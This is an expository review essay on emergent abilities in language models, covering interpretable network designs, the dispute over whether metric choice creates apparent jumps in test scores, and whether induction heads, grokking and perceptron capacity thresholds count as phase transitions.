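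*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) predicts a model's accuracy on long additions from the length of the numbers, assuming that the model uses the same method at every length. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The researchers suggest that Pro may use different methods for different lengths. To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and required a fixed procedure on lists of digits. The formula then fitted all three models. This supports the explanation, although it does not show directly which methods Pro used before. An adder is predictable because it has only one method, but a reasoning model may have several, so someone who has seen it add twenty-digit numbers can't assume that it will treat forty-digit numbers the same way.

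Many current systems avoid the difficulty by writing and running a short program, which hands the sum to ordinary digital arithmetic.

### Networks trained to be more like logic circuits

The networks discussed so far were not trained to be readable. Researchers have also tried to make networks that are easier to read, more like the adder.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, applied an engineer's standard, requiring a complete account of a network's algorithm and how its components carry it out, including in rare cases, with no known way for the network to fail. They trained a small transformer to add and verified that it met this standard. They then copied its parameters into a larger, untrained network and trained the larger network to add and subtract. It reused much of the original circuit for both tasks. If the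 verification covers every case, the small network's ability to add is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But that network did only arithmetic, and the researchers chose its training with verification in mind.

A second approach limits the connections. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given simple task. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the one left in an ordinary model with the same loss.

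One of these learned circuits closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. In it, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to determine which kind to write. This circuit is almost as easy to follow as a wiring diagram, but a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the sparse models in the study were tiny by current standards.

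The networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) come closest to being made of logic gates. Each neuron has two inputs, which are connected at random and never change. Training determines which of the 16 possible functions of two bits the neuron computes. To make backpropagation possible, the bits become numbers between 0 and 1 during training. AND becomes *ab*, for example, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Each neuron outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, and training adjusts the weights. After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary logic circuit.

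These networks are extremely fast. The first ones could classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. A 2024 successor by Petersen and colleagues, with 61 million gates, correctly classified 86.3 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In 2025, Miotti and colleagues trained a similar network to reproduce the rule of the Game of Life exactly. Language is much harder for these networks. A 2025 version for translation performed almost as well as an older type of conventional network, but both translated very badly.

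Like the adder, a finished logic-gate network uses only clean signals of 0 or 1, and each of its gates computes one function that an engineer can name. Yet nobody can tell by inspecting 61 million such gates how they recognise a frog. The neurons in Gao and colleagues' sparse models still work with continuous quantities, but the models have so few connections that their arrangement is readable. A network can therefore have clean signals or a readable arrangement without the other, and training has so far produced both together only in small networks or for simple tasks.

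A logic-gate network is a real logic circuit, so engineers could in principle check it with the software they use to prove chip designs correct. That software compares a design with a specification. For addition, the specification is the equation that every full adder satisfies, but nobody has written down an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a frog.

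## Jumps in test scores and the choice of metric

The claim that abilities appear suddenly is about series of models, whereas research on the insides of networks usually studies one trained model at a time. The main evidence for the claim is test scores. For their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues collected published results instead of training new models. Most of the results came from six series of similarly designed models in different sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and one from Anthropic. The smallest model had 2.1 million parameters and the largest had 540 billion. Their main graphs plot scores against training computation, on an axis where each equal step multiplies the computation by ten.

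Most of the tests used few-shot prompting. The prompt starts with a few solved examples, such as two sums with their answers, and then gives a new problem for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change.

MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, is one of the tests that met their definition, with near-random scores up to some scale and much better ones beyond it. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla series, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. Another is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers had suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters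 without the changes they had proposed.

To find out how common emergence is, two members of Wei's team sorted by hand all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks, 67 were emergent, and no model beat guessing on 45. The remaining 40 fitted no group, for example because they had too few questions. Of the emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that "near-random" has no exact boundary, and others drew it differently. BIG-Bench's creators had cited a task on the periodic table as a case of sudden improvement, but Wei's team listed it as smooth. No type of task was clearly more likely to jump, and a fairly low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent, although some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic.

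### Three-digit addition

Addition is still the standard example. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) repeat figures from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues: GPT-3 got about 1 per cent of three-digit sums right with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore say that three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion.

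GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the largest model took about 14 times as much computation to train as the next largest. The score rose by 72 percentage points between those two models, which is a large increase, but two measurements cannot show whether it was abrupt.

The loss on ordinary text fell smoothly over the same range. This can happen even if addition improves abruptly, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them are digits of a sum. If one token in 100,000 is such a digit, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 (a blind guess among ten digits) to zero, the average falls by only about 0.00002.

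The loss on the task itself is more informative. Wei and colleagues examined it for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, using the LaMDA models. In all six, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among the small models, whose scores were no better than chance. Performance was therefore improving with model size in some way that the scores did not reflect.

### From the loss to the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this observation into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They used "emergent abilities" to mean sharp, unpredictable changes in a model's outputs as scale increases, and argued that many such changes come from the way researchers score the outputs.

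Suppose the loss on each token of an answer is *ℓ*. The model then gives the right token a probability *p* = exp(−*ℓ*). If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *k* tokens right is

*p*ᵏ = exp(−*kℓ*).

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
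| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a model writes ten-token answers and its errors are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors per answer from five to two and raises exact-match accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors but adds about 80 points. If each correct token earned partial credit, the first improvement would raise the score more than the second.

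GPT-3's addition scores fit this explanation well. Scores of 8 and 80 per cent correspond to losses of about 2.5 and 0.22 on the whole answer. If the loss falls as a fixed power of the number of parameters, a curve through these two points predicts a score of 0.9 per cent for the smaller model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Its actual score was about 1 per cent.

Three rounded figures are a weak test of the curve, and it can't extend to much smaller models. At 2.7 billion parameters, it predicts one right answer in about 57,000, far worse than guessing a three-digit number at random. The loss of the smaller models presumably levels off near the value for guessing. The choice of metric doesn't explain why the loss starts to fall at one size and not another.

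Exact-match scoring also cannot make a slow improvement look fast. For accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of about 22, whether the answer has one token or fifty. If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer moves the rise towards larger models but does not make it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. The loss on ordinary text falls by far less than a factor of 22 between small and large models, so a jump also requires a task whose tokens become easier to predict much faster than the average token.

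Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent. Some questions are harder than others, which weakens the effect. If a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80 per cent of tokens right on the other half, it averages 90 per cent per token. Its exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers is then 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if all questions were equally hard.

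Multiple-choice questions have one-step answers, so errors cannot compound, but the scoring still has a threshold. A model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, however narrow the lead, and none otherwise. Zhao describes the resulting score as the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a cutoff. Suppose this quantity follows a bell curve across questions, and each doubling of scale raises its average by one standard deviation. As the average moves from three standard deviations below the cutoff to two above it, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50, 84 and then 98 per cent. If the questions differ more widely in difficulty, the same improvement raises the score more gradually. So the average score rises sharply only if most questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale.

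### Zero out of a hundred

Small tests make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.905. A score of zero is also compatible with a true success rate of 3 per cent. One of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

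Exact-match scoring makes this worse because it produces very low success rates. The model in the first row of the table gets half its tokens right, but a test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one correct answer. On a test of 100 questions, the model would probably appear to have learned nothing.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped. Performance improved gradually when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens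 one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer.

They also generated many more test problems. Every model now scored above chance even on exact-match accuracy, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula *p*ᵏ predicts. This is the stronger of the two results because it uses the original metric and shows that the small models had some ability where the original tests had recorded none.

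Berti and colleagues are not convinced that the jumps have disappeared. The curves with extra test data look smooth partly because their vertical axis is logarithmic, and on the longer problems accuracy still climbs from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the last two models. Both groups are describing the same curve, which has no break on a logarithmic axis but rises steeply on an ordinary one. Because the last model is 26 times the size of the one before it, we can conclude little more from these data.

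Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, so an answer of 2,724 is off by 7,000 but counts as a single error. This is a fair objection to edit distance as a measure of numerical closeness. A more serious worry is that a model can reduce its edit distance by learning to write four digits and stop, without getting better at adding.

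Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the pattern was more general by looking at BIG-Bench, which uses 39 preferred metrics. Only four of them appeared in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, and more than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench cases fell under two: exact match and the all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions. This could be because most tasks use those two metrics, in which case most emergent abilities would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps did not show up under the others.

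Their automatic check used an "emergence score", which divides the range of a series' results by the median step from one model to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, a metric had to score above 100 to be counted, which is a very strict threshold. For example, four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10 points, so their emergence score is only 8.5.

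Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any, in networks that process images. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a cutoff they had chosen, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. In another experiment, larger networks were steadily better at recognising single handwritten characters, but scores jumped when the test required a whole set of characters to be right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the networks, but not how often that happened in the published results for language models.

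The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, but that some of those previously reported appear to be mirages. BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model series (about 88,000, by the paper's own counts) that some could show a jump by chance. In public, Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, a research institute at the university, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper's experiments compare models of different sizes and don't test that claim.

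### When partial credit is useless

In reply to the metric argument, Jason Wei argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reported in 2024. Someone adding up a bill, for example, has no use for an answer with three correct digits out of four. If Wei is right, exact-match accuracy measures what people care about, and a jump in it is a real change in what they can do with a model.

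Barak makes a more general version of the argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step to be right, and one wrong step in a chain of thought can ruin everything after it. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens, but there can be many more steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent of 100-step tasks and 0.004 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. An improvement to 99.9 per cent per step would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it raises the completion rate on 1,000-step tasks to 37 per cent.

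These figures assume that the model corrects none of its errors. If a model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step catches and repairs half of its errors, its success rate on 1,000-step tasks rises from 0.004 to about 0.7 per cent, so error correction can matter as much as accuracy at each step.

If the metric argument is right, researchers might avoid surprises by measuring performance on each step of a task and multiplying the results. Barak replies that nobody may know how to break a task into steps before someone has solved it. Even an exact forecast of the next model's loss might not reveal which new tasks that model will solve. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, similarly objected that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable".

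The practical point is correct and consistent with the mirage paper, which concedes that the best metric depends on what people want. But making this reply means giving up the claim, which many readers took from the original graphs, that something changes suddenly inside the model. If a jump comes from multiplying many small improvements, no such change is needed to explain it.

### Smooth curves without the ability

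Other critics hold that some jumps survive a change of metric. Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022 and rescored three emergent tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. The jumps remained, but a partial-credit metric can still be far from proportional to the number of errors. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so a jump in BLEU is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability.

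A continuous metric can also improve when the ability it is meant to measure does not. Suppose a model gives each of four possible answers a probability of 0.001, and most of the rest goes to text that doesn't answer the question. A larger model gives each answer 0.01. The loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 4.6 because the larger model has learned what answers look like, but it is no better at telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

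Something similar happened in the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. At first, the probabilities of the right and wrong options rose and fell together. The scores improved substantially at the scale where these probabilities separated. A 2023 study by Xia and colleagues found smooth improvement on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks, but it used only the probability of the correct option.

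Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make the same complaint about the Brier score. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 1, and another always gives each of four options 0.25. If each option is correct equally often, the first model has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

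Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in the LaMDA models' task scores disappeared when they used the Brier score. According to Du and colleagues, only the largest LaMDA model did better on these tasks than a model that spreads its probability evenly. The smaller models became less confident in wrong answers as they grew, but the ability itself still appeared only in the largest. This objection depends on the published scores having been divided by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred because the values would otherwise be implausibly good for the smallest model. If they are right, these LaMDA results support the opposite of Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion.

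### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so that only the size of the model and the amount of training differed. Three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a saved version of each about every 43 billion tokens, on 12 sets of questions. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

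When the researchers plotted scores against the loss instead of model size, the models fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time performed about as well as a large model with the same loss. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. None of the 28 smaller models made clear progress on them.

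Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but not beyond 0.75, the value for assigning equal probability to every option. The multiple-choice format is an unlikely explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains the threshold.

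This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every flat start. But the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping, and performance then, in their words, "gradually climbs". They tested continuous measures on only two of the four question sets, and scored the mathematics problems by exact match alone. The value of 2.2 also has no meaning outside this experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how software splits it into tokens.

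Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This removes an oddity of the original definition, under which an ability can belong to "larger models" even though some smaller ones have it. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) failed, and it took less computation to train than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and a different design as possible reasons. They had also plotted MMLU scores against a measure of loss, and advised treating emergence as depending on many correlated quantities.

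Loss alone does not determine a model's abilities either. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities after the kind of training data had changed. Du and colleagues probably found a single curve largely because all their models learned from the same text.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

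A different objection concerns what the tests measure rather than how they are scored. A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, which a model can use to work out what to do. Researchers call this in-context learning. A higher score may therefore mean that the model has become better at using examples, not that it has gained the skill the test is named after.

Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They gave 22 tasks to models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon series. According to Berti and colleagues, models that received no examples did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The two exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with invented words. Wei and colleagues had listed the grammar task among those that improve smoothly rather than in a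 jump.

Lu and colleagues also isolated the effect of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. They concluded that it improves performance without giving models a real ability to reason. In Krakauer and colleagues' summary, the so-called emergent abilities come from two general improvements in larger models: they make better use of examples and, after instruction tuning, follow instructions better.

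If 20 tests jump because models have become better at using examples, they have gained one new ability, not 20. That ability still fits the original definition, and using examples to do a task that the prompt never describes is impressive in its own right. The argument also doesn't establish how the ability grows. If it grows smoothly, something else must explain the jumps, and the way the tests are scored is an obvious candidate.

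Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning still holds, given later models' high scores on mathematics and science questions. Those scores alone cannot refute it, because developers tuned the later models to follow instructions and often trained them to reason in writing. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much larger scale contributed by itself. Lu and colleagues' conclusion is best read as applying to the models they tested.

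The model size at which instruction tuning starts to help depends on how the model is designed and trained, and it fell quickly. In early results collected by Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers got it to work in a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a method that also used human feedback outperformed much larger models in the judgement of human raters.

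### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews still disagree about how much the metric argument explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) states that apparent emergence "largely evaporates" under continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested but describes only the case against it. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous", and mentions that their paper has more than 5,500 citations. That description is hard to defend, because their paper offers a definition and a set of graphs but no mechanism. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the metric argument alongside the work of Du and colleagues, and notes that the question has shifted from whether a metric is continuous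 to how its values compare with a baseline such as guessing.

Barez and colleagues take the middle position that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. This fits the evidence better, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, including some within a single training run.

Berti and colleagues describe newer evidence that includes an experiment on factual knowledge by Gu and colleagues (2025). Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found two abrupt transitions in what models learned, one as the models got larger and one as the share of biographies increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on unseen text, a measure with no all-or-nothing threshold.

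By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 tests, using public scores for thousands of models. But such a collection is not well suited to finding one, because the models differ in their training data and methods. Each series may have its own threshold, and a curve fitted to all the models together would be smooth even if every series had a jump.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the role of chance in training, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Most points on Wei and colleagues' graphs represent a single training run from one random start. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes and tested them on tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the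 share of successful runs rose smoothly.

Suppose, for example, that a training run scores either 10 or 90 per cent, and that the chance of the higher score is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 26 to 42, 58 and 74 per cent. Someone who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 10 or 90 per cent, and could easily mistake the size that first scores 90 for a threshold.

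Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups in language models, after resetting parts of two small Qwen models and training each 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The groups remained distinct when they measured the loss per token on MMLU, so scoring alone did not create them. Nobody knows whether the same thing happens when developers train a large model from scratch, because doing that hundreds of times would be too expensive.

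Berti and colleagues agree with Krakauer and colleagues that only evidence from inside a network can settle a case. Researchers now have some evidence of this kind for a few abilities, but they have not yet looked for it for most of the 137 on Jason Wei's list.

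## Are any of the jumps phase transitions?

Wei and colleagues compared their typical curve to a phase transition, but physicists require more than a steep curve to use that term. Several research groups have looked inside networks for the other features of a phase transition, mostly by following one network through training rather than comparing finished models of different sizes.

### What physicists require

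Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, but heat knocks them out of line. Above about 770 °C they point in all directions and their effects cancel. Below that temperature most of the atoms in a region line up, and the region is magnetic.

In iron, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms line up, is the order parameter. It is zero in the hot phase and above zero in the cold one. The iron's organisation also changes, because distant atoms point the same way only in the cold phase.

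The change is sharp only in a large magnet. In a simple textbook model, each atom points up or down and influences all the others equally. At 20 per cent below the critical temperature (counting from absolute zero), the magnetisation is about 0.7 of its maximum, however many atoms there are. At 25 per cent above it, chance leaves a small imbalance between up and down: about 0.2 with 100 atoms, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. As the magnet grows, the curve of magnetisation against temperature bends more sharply between the two phases, approaching a corner. Physicists can't build an infinite magnet, so they repeat the measurement at several sizes and check that the curve sharpens as the theory predicts, a method called finite-size scaling.

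A system of one size can show a steep S-curve without a phase transition. When a magnetic field is turned gradually from down to up, the magnetisation of atoms that don't interact with each other follows an S-curve, which can be extremely steep at low temperatures. But the average curve is the same for ten atoms as for ten trillion, because each atom responds only to the field.

Sharpening alone doesn't show a phase transition either. Suppose each of these independent atoms has a 52 per cent chance of pointing up, and we record only whether more than half do. That happens about 62 per cent of the time with 100 atoms and almost always with 10,000. The pass-or-fail record produces a step without any organisation among the atoms, just as all-or-nothing scoring can produce one on a test.

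The magnet's transition is continuous because the magnetisation grows from zero as the iron cools. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps. The two phases can then exist side by side, and a system can remain in the old phase for a while after conditions favour the new one. For example, very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C.

Zhao applies the same standard to neural networks. He considers talk of phase transitions only qualitative unless someone names an order parameter and a limit in which the change becomes sharp.

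### Induction heads

The best-documented abrupt change inside language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this behaviour with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

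This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position that follows it, so the activity at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the second head finds the position with that record and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

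"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The paper places the rise between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, although its notes on the small models give 1 to 3 billion. For the large models, this is the first one or two per cent of training.

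Induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss showed a small bump. Few abilities are common enough in ordinary text to show up in the average loss. Some predictions got worse during the change. For example, one passage mentions Mrs Dursley twice before Mrs Potter, and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now gave more weight to "Dursley".

Several experiments suggest that the induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer transformers cannot form the two-step mechanism, and they never made the jump. The researchers altered the design so that a single head could match a token by what came before it. With this change, one-layer models made the jump and two-layer models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models also removed almost all of their in-context learning.

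Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence for large models as correlational. They did not remove heads from those models, and both changes may have a common cause. For example, a network may become able to combine the work of different layers at that point, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

This case has a clear change of organisation and a graded internal measure, the share of a head's attention that goes to the position where the pattern predicts the next token. There is no evidence, though, that the change gets sharper as models get larger. The researchers saved the large models only when the number of training steps had doubled, about 15 times in all, which is too few to measure how abrupt the change was. They compared it to melting ice, but only as a possible analogy.

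Later experiments weaken the comparison with a magnet. The networks in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) had to use examples in the prompt to choose the correct label for an item. For a while they guessed between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in these experiments developed the behaviour gradually, and the sharp change came from adding their contributions together.

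*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified model with only 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them grow large during training, and together they form an induction head and account for the drop in loss. When the researchers let only those three vary, training went much the same way, but slightly faster.

A short calculation shows how so few quantities can produce an abrupt change. Let three numbers start at 0.01, each growing at a rate equal to the product of the other two. They take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only nine more to reach 1. Suppose the network's success depends on the product of all three. That product rises from a millionth to a thousandth in the first 90 units, then to 1 in the last nine. The equations are smooth and don't depend on having a large number of parts, whereas a magnet's transition requires a huge number of atoms.

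The new organisation may not last either. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with artificial data in which in-context learning appeared and then gave way to recalling answers stored in the weights, while the training loss kept falling.

### Attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar sequence in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Partway through training, during a sharp drop in the loss, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. They report that the models' scores on a grammar test improved only afterwards, and that suppressing the attention pattern delayed the improvement. This supports a causal link between the two.

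A threshold in the grammar test cannot explain an earlier change in attention or in the loss. Krakauer and colleagues reject most claims of emergence in language models, but they accept this kind of result as a candidate for emergence. The loss falls suddenly, and the model forms a new internal syntactic structure that seems to allow a simpler description. The evidence still does not include a series of increasingly large models in which the change becomes more abrupt.

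### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97. They trained each network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training sums right but did little better than chance on the others. Its visible results then hardly changed for a long time, until its test accuracy rose sharply. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

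Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It used trigonometry to add, much like the circles for ordinary sums in larger models. The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by the modulus. It then combines two numbers with the identity

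cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and a matching one for the sine. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

As with those circles, a single wave barely separates neighbouring answers, so the network adds the scores from several waves. With a modulus of 97, a wave that goes round once gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Adding a second wave that goes round ten times makes the right answer's lead over its neighbours about 100 times as large.

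Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished mechanism, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They defined progress measures, continuous internal quantities that show how far the mechanism has formed. One such measure is how well the network performs when everything except the relevant waves is removed from its output. The measures showed the mechanism growing steadily throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete and the network was losing the parts that had memorised individual sums.

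Grokking is therefore a change of organisation, but most of that change is gradual. A progress measure is a better candidate for an order parameter than test accuracy because it tracks what changed inside the network. Its smooth growth is evidence against a sudden internal change, but not against a phase transition, since every quantity changes smoothly in a finite system.

Varma and colleagues (2023) explained the delay as a competition between memorising and following the rule. Training of this kind usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Both methods fit the training sums, but weight decay favours the rule if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Memorising more sums requires larger parameters, while the rule requires parameters of about the same size for any number of sums. The amount of training data should therefore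 determine which method the network ends up using. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked could return to memorising if it continued training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

That experiment is closer to physics than the original curve is, because varying the amount of data and watching which solution survives is like varying the temperature of iron and waiting for it to settle. Liu and colleagues (2023) could also produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the network's starting parameters, so the task does not make the long delay inevitable.

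### Thresholds that follow from a proof

For some simplified networks, mathematicians can calculate what happens as the size goes to infinity. One of the oldest examples is a perceptron with *N* weights that must fit *P* random input patterns, each labelled 0 or 1 by a coin toss. A result Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that the chance of some setting of the weights getting every label right equals the chance of getting fewer than *N* heads in *P* − 1 coin tosses.

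| Weights | 1.8 patterns per weight | 2 patterns per weight | 2.2 patterns per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 50% | 0.001% |

The control parameter is the number of patterns per weight. The larger the perceptron, the more abruptly its chance of success falls at two patterns per weight, and in the infinite limit the fall becomes a step. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that a review by Kinzel discussed this threshold in terms of phase transitions. Kinzel treated the sudden failure of an overloaded Hopfield memory the same way. So neural networks can have true phase transitions, though the perceptron's threshold concerns whether suitable weights exist (expressivity), not whether training finds them.

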